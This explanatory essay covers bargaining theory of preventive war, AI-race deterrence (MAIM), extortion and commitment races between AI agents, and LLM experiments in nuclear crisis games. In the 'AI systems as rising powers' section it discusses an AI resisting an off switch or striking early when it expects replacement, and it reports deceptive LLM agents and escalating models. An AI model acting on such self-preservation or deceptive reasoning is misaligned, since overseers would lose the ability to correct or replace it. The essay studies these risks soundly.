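War today is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A and 50 to B. B can offer A the whole 100 today to keep the peace. But B will be stronger tomorrow, and will then need to leave A only what A would get by fighting, which is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. Peace therefore gives A at most 120, so A attacks. Both sides would prefer to war a deal that gave A 135 over the two days and B 65, but B would have to give A 35 tomorrow, when 20 would be enough to avoid war.

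The example assumes that B makes the final demand tomorrow. If A made it, A would get 40 instead of 20, and peace would be possible. A larger shift causes war whoever makes the demand. If A's chance of winning tomorrow were below 0.2, B could get more than 70 by fighting then, so A could not believe any promise to leave it the 30 it needs. Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails when the rising side's payoff from fighting grows by more than the surplus from peace. With this larger shift, the surplus is the 20 that war would destroy, and B's payoff from fighting would grow by more than that, from 50 today to over 70 tomorrow.

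The more destructive a war would be, the larger the power shift needed to provoke a preventive attack. In Powell's version with endless rounds and very patient states, a war that destroys 20% of everything at stake is worth starting only if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half of everything at stake, no shift is large enough to justify attacking.

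### What a forecast changes

A attacked because it was certain that it would decline. Suppose A thinks the shift is only 50% likely. If the shift doesn't come, A can get 60 tomorrow, so it expects an average of 40 tomorrow and up to 140 in total.

| How likely A thinks the shift is | Most that peace can give A | What war today gives A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 140 | 130 | A deal is possible |
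| 75% | 130 | 130 | A is indifferent |
| 100% | 120 | 130 | A attacks |

If both sides instead have a perfect forecast and the shift comes half the time, war breaks out half the time, where before there was none. If A sets today's terms, it averages 140 with or without the forecast, while B's average falls from 60 to 50. A gains nothing on average, but once it knows the shift is coming, attacking is its best choice.

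An accurate forecast can also prevent wars. If A thinks there is a 90% chance that B is about to grow stronger, and can learn nothing more, A attacks every time. With a perfect forecast, A would not attack in the 10% of cases where B isn't about to grow stronger.

Bas and Schub argue in *Peaceful Uncertainty* that earlier models predicted too much war because they assumed that states know how power will shift. In their own model, states have to estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities, and commitment problems still cause wars, but less often. Their analysis of data on wars between states supports this. *Essays on Power Shifts, Information Uncertainty and International Conflict*, a Vanderbilt University dissertation, also finds that large expected shifts are less likely to start wars when the forecast is more uncertain. It adds that a rising state can be safer from attack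 if its opponent can't tell deliberate stalling in negotiations from an unavoidable delay, because the opponent may wait, and the shift may be over before it acts.

Expected shifts in power do seem to cause some wars. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to predict states' future power and found that a state was more likely to be attacked when its predicted chance of winning a later war rose. All this evidence is weakened by using researchers' forecasts in place of what leaders believed at the time. A government may have missed a shift that was obvious in the data, or feared one that never came.

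Leaders can also be more confident in a forecast than its accuracy warrants. In *Are You Certain?*, Schub argues that certainty about an opponent's military promotes peace when the evidence justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often think their information is more precise than it is, and greater certainty can then make war more likely. Schub expects this error to be most common when leaders have no combat experience or when the officials in charge of diplomacy don't contribute to the estimates. In the example, if an adviser reports a 50% chance of a shift as 90%, A attacks every time, and half of those wars are against a B that wasn't going to grow.

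AI forecasters might make fewer such errors. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that the ten best AI systems statistically tied with ten professional human forecasters on questions from May to August 2026. But those questions had answers within months, and errors in a forecast of who will be stronger in ten years can't be corrected that quickly.

### Growth that cannot be stopped and arming that is chosen

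So far, we have assumed that B grows stronger without choosing to. Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a decision to build weapons. In their model, perfect visibility of that decision guarantees peace, which looks like the opposite of Powell's conclusion.

Kocher argues in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* that because weapons programs take years to pay off, a stronger state that can see one from the start can attack before the weapons are ready, so its rival has no reason to start one. He contrasts this with the economic growth of Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both gained on the United States, but neither chose to turn its wealth into a large military or nuclear weapons, and Washington never treated them as threats to its security.

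Suppose B loses 10 by arming but, if A doesn't stop it, later gains 40 that A loses. A can prevent this by attacking in time, but that leaves A 20 worse off than peace with an unarmed B. A would rather lose 20 than 40, so it attacks whenever it sees B arming. If A would always detect arming, B would lose 10 and gain nothing, so it doesn't arm. The online appendix gives the exact conditions.

Suppose A detects arming only half the time. If A never attacked without evidence, B would always arm, because a 50% chance of gaining 40 is worth more than 10. But if B always armed, A would do better to attack without waiting for evidence. In equilibrium, both sides randomize, with B arming two-thirds of the time and A attacking half the time when it has seen no evidence of arming.

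| Chance that A detects arming | Chance that B arms | Chance of war | Share of wars in which B was not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 56% | 72% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0 | 0 | – |

These costs are invented, but the pattern follows from the formulas in the appendix. As detection improves, finding nothing becomes better evidence that B is innocent, so A attacks without evidence less often and B arms more. Even so, Debs and Monteiro prove that better detection always lowers the probability of war, or leaves it at zero, and reduces the share of wars that are mistakes. They apply the theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

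This result is more encouraging than the earlier one, in which giving A a mediocre test of whether B was weak or resolute could start wars. B couldn't change its type in that case, but here it can respond to better detection by not arming. The appendix also assumes that A never gets a false alarm. A detector that sometimes mistook a harmless project for a weapon would cause some wars even when B had given up arming.

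Debs and Monteiro agree with Powell more than it first appears. A's threat deters B only because A would attack if it saw a dangerous shift in power coming, and Powell's argument explains why it would. B therefore stops the shift if it can, and nobody fights. If it can't, deterrence can't work, and the forecast leads A to attack. Bas and Schub's finding that uncertainty promotes peace makes most sense for shifts that can't be stopped, such as those from a growing population or economy. Uncertainty about secret weapons programs makes war more likely.

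A can also forecast B's strength without knowing what B will do with it. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) examines a declining state that doesn't know whether the rising state shares its goals. A hostile rising state has a reason to act friendly until it is strong. In Yoder's model, the declining state can hedge by containing the rising state a little, without going to war. This makes pretending to be friendly less attractive to a hostile state, so friendly behavior becomes better evidence of good intentions. In the model, this evidence is enough to prevent war even when the power shift is large, and preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that the rising state's goals are incompatible with its own.

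The example with two prizes assumes that whatever B gets tomorrow, A loses. An AI system able to read a rival's values could therefore prevent a war if it found the rival harmless, but finding a threat could remove its last reason not to attack.

### When learning more doesn't end the fighting

Field data can't easily separate ignorance from the inability to commit, because most wars involve both. Quek tried to separate them in the laboratory in *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2017). The commitment problem sharply increased fighting. When power was shifting, players who also had private information did not fight significantly more or less. This fits Powell's account, though players in a laboratory have much less to lose than states and may attack more readily.

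Powell also doubts that ignorance can explain long wars. If two sides fight because each is unsure of the other's strength or resolve, they should learn about both as they fight. He quotes Fearon as saying that after a few years, both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve quite well. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Wars between states are usually shorter (the 78 fought from 1816 to 1985 lasted about 15 months on average), so ignorance could explain them better.

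Learning more about an adversary sometimes leads to war. In the 1930s, Britain and France didn't know how much Hitler wanted, and they made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Powell thinks war came because British leaders learned more about his aims, not because Britain and France underestimated his demands, as the usual theory holds. After Hitler occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, British leaders became more confident that nothing they were willing to give would be enough. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him."

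Germany's ignorance of whether Britain would fight may still have mattered. Britain had backed down over Czechoslovakia, and Hitler could reasonably have expected it to do the same over Poland. Powell accepts that this could explain 1939, but thinks it a poor explanation for Germany's air offensive and invasion plans in the summer of 1940, because Britain had already shown by then that it would fight.

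A state may also foresee that it can keep the peace only at great expense. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the United States could deter the Soviet Union by staying far ahead in nuclear weapons. He worried that the cost of doing this indefinitely might "drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship, and that the country might have to consider starting a war at a moment of its choosing. Eisenhower was right that the Soviet arsenal would grow, but he never attacked. An accurate forecast of decline gives a state a motive for war, but other considerations can outweigh it.

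### AI systems as rising powers

Power could shift much faster between humans and AI systems than it usually does between states. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have roughly as much power as humanity and goals that conflict with ours. He gives three reasons to expect them to become stronger. Developers can improve them fairly predictably by using more data and computing power. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow. And AI systems can help to build better AI systems, which accelerates progress.

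The first of these makes AI progress easier to forecast and the second makes it harder, so they create different dangers. When growth is steady and predictable, the declining side can see exactly what is coming. Sudden jumps are hard to foresee, which may keep things calm for a while, but Goldstein cites Fearon's later work to argue that they are also harder to bargain over. In that work, two sides bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. Rational states never fight if each small concession shifts power only a little, but they may fight if one concession includes a mountain pass that suddenly makes its owner much stronger.

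Humans and AI systems might have to bargain over things that, like that mountain pass, affect the balance of power. One of Goldstein's examples is whether an AI system may improve itself. Any compromise that allows some improvement also allows some shift in power. An off switch raises the same problem in reverse, because agreeing to one weakens the AI system. An AI system could also be the declining side. If it expects its developers to replace it next year with a more obedient model, it has a reason to act early.

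Goldstein recommends better measurements of what AI systems can do, to reduce disagreement about who would win, and limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. These recommendations conflict, because a good series of measurements would also give both sides a more reliable forecast of the power shift. Better measurement is much safer if the limits on growth are in place first.

### War before superintelligence

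The nearer danger may be a war between states over who builds the most powerful AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also imply a risk of preventive attack. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. If both assumptions are right, the state that is losing the race has good reason to attack before the other finishes.

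In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) share this worry and add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles. Two governments could disagree about who is ahead, or each could think the other is about to win. The advantage may also be smaller than the racers think. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden nuclear submarines or make missile defenses airtight, but Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such efforts and even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to erase any lead. A mistaken fear of a first strike could still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis, so an accurate forecast that no decisive shift is coming would be very valuable.

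Nuclear weapons make an all-out preventive war very unattractive. In the example with two prizes, A no longer gains by attacking if each side would lose at least 40 from the fighting itself. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but let China get the bomb in 1964. That was one of the largest and most foreseeable shifts in power of the century, and it did not cause a preventive war. But an attack on an AI project might involve far smaller losses than a war.

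In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on the threat of preventive attack. They expect states to stop any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, whether by secretly degrading its training runs, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by bombing its data centers. If every state expects this, none should make such a bid. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading AI powers' position. To keep it stable, they recommend clear rules about escalation, data centers far from cities, and enough transparency for rivals to see what is happening inside them.

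MAIM is close to Debs and Monteiro's deterrence, so their model can be used to check it. Suppose again that A detects half of B's dangerous projects, but that A loses only 5 by sabotaging B, compared with 20 by going to war. A now attacks 56% of the time instead of 67%, and its average loss from attacking falls from about 13 to about 3. But in 70% of the attacks, B wasn't building anything dangerous, because A loses so little from sabotage that it is willing to act on much weaker suspicion. These mistaken attacks may be tolerable if the damage is a spoiled training run, but much less so if B retaliates.

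The model also assumes that arming costs B something. But AI research can pay for itself, and a company may want a more powerful AI system for reasons unrelated to war. In that case, B arms in the model even if A is sure to notice and attack, because A gives B no more in peace than B would get if attacked. To stop the project, A would have to offer B a better peace or threaten something worse than sabotage.

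*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM would have the benefit of slowing down both sides, but might not last. If AI projects became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could stop each other only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default outcome and would probably be safer than an arms race, but that a state could still build an AI system it couldn't control.

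Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a superpower would not stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They think threats of sabotage are likely anyway, and that the useful work is making them less dangerous. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, also treats the claim that states will forcibly stop their rivals as a forecast that could be wrong. The decision not to attack China's nuclear program is some evidence against the forecast. Israel's strikes on two reactors are evidence for it, but neither target could retaliate with nuclear weapons.

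### Limits and payments

A limit on a rival's growth can remove a declining agent's reason to attack, even if the rival keeps growing. In the example with two prizes, A attacks because peace leaves it 10 short. If a binding limit on B's growth kept A's chance of winning tomorrow at 0.4 instead of 0.3, A would get 30 tomorrow and 130 in total, enough to make peace as good as war. B would get 70, compared with 50 from war, so it should be willing to accept the limit. But the limit works only if B can't escape it later, when it would want to.

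A payment of 10 would also close the gap, as long as B makes it today. B already offers the whole of today's prize, so the extra 10 would have to come from somewhere else, such as an irrevocable stake in B's companies. But a payment that made A or B much stronger would create a new power shift. Goldstein suggests trade for a related reason. If humans and AI systems both profit from dealing with each other under property and contract law, the stronger side has more to lose by breaking the agreement.

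When B can choose whether to arm, it is A that has to make concessions, in return for B not arming. Debs and Monteiro find that this arrangement can fail even if both sides are very patient. B may demand so much that A would rather attack, since an attack disarms B for a time without any concessions. The longer an attack would keep B disarmed, the harder it is for B to get concessions.

Better forecasting does help the two sides set the size of these deals. If A knows it will lose 10 from the shift, it can ask for 10, but if it fears losing 50, it may ask for more than B would ever give. If nobody can tell whether the shift will come, the two sides could agree that B compensates A only if it does. They would need a measure of B's strength that both accept, and a way to hold B to the agreement once it is strong enough to refuse.

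## Does predicting an opponent's commitments help or invite exploitation?

If a rising agent could bind itself to compensate a declining one, the two could avoid a preventive war. But agents can also bind themselves to greedy demands, which work best against opponents that predict them and adapt.

Suppose A and B each demand part of a prize of 100, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. B has bound itself to demand 90. If A predicts this, its best reply is to ask for 10. If A doesn't predict it and asks for 50, both get nothing. A's prediction therefore earns A 10 but B 90. If A has also bound itself to demand 90, both get nothing, however well they understand each other.

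B does better by committing to demand 90 than by splitting evenly if A gives way more than five times in nine. If nobody could predict commitments and everyone asked for 50 out of habit, B would gain nothing by committing.

Now imagine a large population of agents that meet in pairs. Stubborn agents always bind themselves to the same greedy demand. Adaptive agents predict perfectly, so they give way to stubborn ones and split evenly with each other. If agents switch to whichever approach pays better, the population settles where both pay the same:

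| Stubborn agents' demand | Share of agents that are stubborn | Meetings that end with nothing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Without prediction, everyone would have kept getting 50. This invented population is a worst case because it has no reputations and its adaptive agents never refuse a bad deal.

### Extortion without a demand

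An agent can also exploit an adaptive opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the game has no known last round, and each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Researchers had generally assumed that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair share in this game. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that such strategies exist. Player X first picks an "extortion factor", such as 3. X's average score then exceeds 1 by three times as much as Y's does, whatever Y does. X only has to remember the previous round:

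| What happened in the last round | Chance that X cooperates now |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

If Y always defects, both players end up with 1 point per round. Y's best reply is to cooperate every time. X then defects in about four rounds out of 11, so Y averages 21/11, or about 1.91, and X averages 41/11, or about 3.73. Mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

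A longer memory would not help Y. Press and Dyson also simulated a Y that kept making small changes to raise its own score while playing against an X with an extortion factor of 5. In every run, Y ended up cooperating fully, and X scored about 3.94 while Y scored about 1.59. X needs to know almost nothing about Y except that Y will adapt. X's greed is limited mainly because Y's best score falls toward 1 as the factor rises, which leaves Y with little reason to cooperate.

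Press and Dyson think Y can do better if it has a theory of mind, meaning it recognizes that X could change its strategy in response to what Y does. Y can then defect, hurting both players, in the hope that X will settle for less. This turns the contest into an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing.

Y could refuse by playing tit for tat, copying X's last move. A tit-for-tat player gets the same average score as its opponent in the long run, and X's three-to-one rule allows equal scores only when both players get 1 point per round. If Y always cooperated instead, Y would score about 0.9 points more per round and X about 2.7 more. If X notices, it will do better by switching to a fair strategy. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues more broadly that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

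But Y's refusal works only if X is still paying attention. Press and Dyson suggest that an extortioner facing a purely adaptive opponent should fix its strategy and stop paying attention. Once X has done this, Y's best choice is to give in, and modeling X more accurately would not change that. Y is protected if X predicts, before fixing its strategy, that Y will refuse.

### Does extortion last?

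Extortioners do badly against each other, and they meet more often as extortion spreads through a population. In a reply to Press and Dyson on the website Edge, the mathematicians Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak pointed out that if two players each use a strategy that guarantees them twice the other's gain, neither gains anything.

Dyson pointed to a tournament run by the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin. An extortionate strategy won many of its matches but had a low total score, while a generous strategy scored high despite winning few. Later evolutionary models also favored generous strategies, in which a player accepts most of the loss when cooperation breaks down.

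These results describe how extortion fares when a whole population can copy it, which may not matter to an AI agent negotiating with one counterpart. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they were facing a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given. A likely reason is that people saw no point in punishing a program to change its behavior. If so, an AI agent that can prove its strategy is fixed would have the same advantage.

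It could also help if both players understood these strategies. A player who understands them can set the other's average score anywhere from 1 to 3, whatever the other does. Press suggested a treaty in which each player sets the other's score to 3 and lowers it for a while if the other cheats. Neither can gain by cheating, because neither controls its own score.

### Commitment races

If the first agent to commit gets the better deal, every agent has a reason to commit quickly. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this could be disastrous for AI systems that choose actions purely by their expected consequences. Such a system will bully others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a believable threat, even an outrageous one.

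An agent of this kind may prefer to commit before it learns more. Once it knows that a rival has committed to 90, its best choice is to take 10. If it commits to 90 first and the rival finds out in time, the rival takes 10 instead. The outcome depends on which agent learns of the other's commitment while it can still adapt, not on which commits first. Agents would therefore make their most important commitments when they know least about each other.

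This can cause a war between agents that only want to be treated fairly. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide early to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of its maximum possible gain.

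Suppose A and B have 100 to divide, but B has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each side 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two-thirds of the most each could use. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, their demands add up to about 117, so they fight, and each believes the other is demanding more than its fair share.

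People rarely end up in such fights, partly because they can't easily make unbreakable commitments. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems may be able to bind themselves by changing their own code, and may find it easier to prove they have done so. Concern for reputation might also restrain them less. But he isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

One objection is that a commitment is useless if the other side doesn't see it. In the game of Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel achieves nothing if the other driver is wearing a blindfold. In Poulsen's experiment, students who openly refused to look at their partner's demand usually got an even split. But refusing to look is also a kind of commitment. If one driver throws out the wheel, expecting to be seen, and the other puts on a blindfold and drives straight, they crash.

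Agents could promise to withdraw a demand if it clashes with another agent's. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers this for two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. If one had promised to back down in such a case, the other could exploit the promise by demanding more. Each may therefore prefer an unconditional demand. Clifton argues that no amount of skill at disclosure or commitment fully solves this, because agents will sometimes have to commit without knowing what others will commit to.

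### Programs that read each other's code

In some games, an agent can respond to its opponent's commitments without being exploitable. Suppose two people each submit a program to play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. Both submit the instruction "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect." The programs cooperate, and neither person would gain by submitting a different program, because the other program would defect. Moshe Tennenholtz named this kind of solution a program equilibrium in 2004.

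A test for identical code fails if one programmer adds a comma. Patrick LaVictoire and co-authors (2014) studied more flexible programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate. When two such programs meet, each one's choice depends on the other's, but they can still prove cooperation because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. A proof of it would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists, and the programs can find it if they search for long enough. Against a program that always defects, they find no proof of cooperation, so they defect.

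Mutual cooperation is an obvious goal in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there is no obvious way to divide a prize. Programs could enforce a 50–50, 60–40 or 90–10 split equally well, so the players still have to settle on the same split, as with Di Giovanni and Clifton's devices.

Programs that read each other perfectly can still end up in conflict. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants choosing a meeting time for their owners. The first time slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both owners get 0.

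Each owner expects the other to submit a program that requests its owner's favorite slot but switches if the opposing program never switches. The best reply is a program that never switches, so both owners submit one and no meeting is scheduled. Each program can read the other's code, but neither is written to respond to it.

### Language models in open-source games

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write and understand programs of this kind. They first showed models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and disguised class names, and 84% of the time when they scrambled every name in the code.

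Agents based on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each agent could study its opponent's last program before writing its own next one. Some agents had instructions to maximize their own score, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive when it helped them. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not do substantially better than them. The agents instructed not to deceive or exploit lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds.

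Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used these scores to simulate which kinds of agent would spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In a second game, players moved around a grid collecting colored coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's color hurt the opponent. Agents that only maximized their own score took over in this game.

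Being able to read an opponent's code did not reliably lead to cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first stage and later relied mainly on how the opponent had played. The models that wrote the programs are now well behind the best available, and newer ones might write better programs. A bigger limitation is that neither game makes the players choose between several efficient divisions, the situation in which commitment races are most dangerous.

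### Making greed unprofitable

An agent can also discourage greedy demands by sometimes refusing them. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed accepting such a demand with a probability just below the demander's fair share divided by the amount demanded. Suppose A thinks an even split of 100 is fair, and B demands 60. A accepts with a probability slightly below 50/60, so B expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for 50. If B demands 90, A accepts a little less than 56% of the time.

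The rule also limits the damage when agents honestly disagree about fairness. In the example where B has no use for more than 50, A demands 67 and B thinks A should get 50. Following the rule, B accepts almost three-quarters of the time instead of always going to war. B expects about 25 from this, compared with 33 if it always gave in.

Refusing hurts both sides, and it deters only an opponent that can predict it. If B has already bound itself to demanding 90 and now ignores A, A expects less than 6 from following the rule but would get 10 by giving in. Because A must follow the rule even when giving in would be better, the rule is itself a commitment, though a fairly safe one.

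Kokotajlo agrees that a sensible agent would probably do something like this, but he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be sensible in this way. Yudkowsky has not derived the rule from a general theory of rational choice, and others who have worked on the problem for years doubt that it has a neat solution. Even if it does, an early AI system or its developers could make a bad commitment before finding that solution.

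### Making clashes less destructive

Agents that cannot agree on how to divide something may still agree on a less destructive way to fight over it. This idea underlies safe Pareto improvements such as surrogate goals and the plan to claim the desert without armies.

DiGiovanni and colleagues build these improvements into programs that can renegotiate. Each program has a default demand. If the defaults clash and both programs are willing to renegotiate, they look for a better outcome that both accept. Otherwise they stand by their defaults. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI system demands 50% and another 80%, with a doomsday device as the penalty for refusal. Their renegotiation programs keep the same demands, but if the demands clash, both systems try to seize control without using the device.

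The agents could still disagree about which improvement to adopt. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, players are never worse off for being willing to renegotiate up to a minimum. Each player's minimum is its lowest payoff across all efficient outcomes, meaning those where neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1 for each owner, so the assistants would choose the third slot instead of missing each other.

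The guarantee is much weaker when the agents are dividing a prize. One efficient way to divide a prize of 100 is to give it all to the other side, so each agent's guaranteed minimum is 0. If a clash would leave both with nothing, the guarantee adds nothing. But if the clash would also destroy 40 of what each side already owned, the guarantee would save each of them that 40. It therefore protects against outcomes worse than surrender, which matter most in a catastrophic war.

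The proof also assumes that nobody will bargain harder against an agent because it is willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda questions this, and says that one of the programs in the proof needs reworking because it invites exploitation by offering a fallback unconditionally. An agent could instead offer the fallback only to opponents that hadn't raised their demands because of it. To check this, it would need to know what an opponent would have demanded from somebody else. That requires a very detailed model of the opponent, and the agenda leaves open whether some improvements could work without one.

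It is also unclear what counts as raising a demand. Suppose an agent demands 60 whether or not its opponent agrees to renegotiate, but would have demanded only 50 if it had known the opponent would refuse. The agent isn't punishing the opponent for agreeing, but it asks for more because it expects a clash to be harmless. If the opponent then refuses, the higher demand makes a real fight more likely. Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs to avoid this too.

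Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose a way to remove the waste while keeping a clash just as bad for the players. In a game of Chicken much like their earlier one, a crash again gives each driver −9, and every other outcome gives the two drivers a total of 6. The drivers choose on paper as before, but now they agree never to crash in reality. If their paper choices amount to a crash, they still receive the 6 from avoiding a real one, but they pay 24 to an outside investor. This leaves them with −18 in total, the same as a real crash.

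The investor buys this right in advance. If each driver would go straight one time in six, a crash on paper has a 1 in 36 chance, so the right is worth about 0.67. The drivers split that money and have the same incentives as before. But they must not learn the price before they choose, because they could infer from it how the investor expects them to play. They must also not make other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by making a crash on paper more likely.

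In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's tests on random games, payments between the players also tended to make it harder for them to agree on which improvement to use, since money gives them something else to divide.

In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, unless hasty commitments have ruled them out. The center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer options, and whether giving them material on the subject helps. It also plans to advise AI companies on how to keep these options open. So far, it has found models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

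## What do AI systems do when they model each other in a conflict?

Few experiments both let AI systems fight each other and measure how well they predict each other. In the surrogate-goal tests, models only responded to threats that researchers had written, and in the open-source games they competed for points. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers and made each one forecast its opponent's action before every move.

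The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. After making its forecast, a model chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions in words. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game.

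| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error (points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached the level of a strategic nuclear threat | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

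Payne presents the forecast errors as results from games without a deadline, but they seem to cover the whole tournament, since they come from about 650 forecasts, or two for each of the 329 turns. The errors are also hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. A difference of 85 points near the bottom is roughly the distance from a diplomatic protest to deep strikes inside enemy territory, while near the top it is less than one step.

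All but one of the games reached the level of tactical nuclear use or higher, though some of the actions counted were threats. GPT-5.2 never chose all-out war. The simulation sometimes replaced a move with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and it did so twice when GPT-5.2 had already chosen a drastic move. Gemini deliberately started an all-out war once.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of moves.

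The rules partly explain this. A player that conceded while its opponent didn't would lose territory, and Payne's scenarios included warnings that players would lose their allies or their country if they backed down. Any territory one side gained, the other lost, so no settlement could give both sides more territory than fighting would. Payne did not specify what else the two states wanted, so it is unclear whether these wars were costly conflicts.

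### Good forecasts that stopped working

In games without a deadline, Claude beat both other models every time, and GPT-5.2 lost every game. Claude noticed that GPT-5.2 kept doing less than it had threatened, and pushed harder. The pessimistic position predicts this, since an agent that accurately models a restrained opponent can tell how far it is safe to go.

GPT-5.2 understood Claude less well. Claude did what it signaled 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but usually went further than it signaled at higher levels. GPT-5.2 attributed this to poor self-control, while Payne thinks it was deliberate. Gurney notes that an agent usually starts by projecting its own level of sophistication onto an opponent, and GPT-5.2 may have made a similar mistake about Claude's motives.

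When games had a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight against the other models, including all three against Claude. Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of a 12-turn standoff. It thought GPT-5.2's resolve might be cracking because GPT-5.2 had not followed through on a nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear test, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy major cities and won. In a 15-turn contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 chose the same conventional offensive five turns in a row. Claude predicted another, but GPT-5.2 used a nuclear weapon on the final turn. In one game, Gemini recognized that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real strike, but still predicted only a threat.

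Claude and Gemini correctly described GPT-5.2's past behavior but failed to predict what it would do when it was losing and had no later turn to recover. An optimist can fairly call this a failure of modeling, but a better forecast might not have made these games calmer. Territory moved according to the gap between the two sides' actions, so if Claude had foreseen the threat against its cities, it could have protected its lead by making an equally extreme threat.

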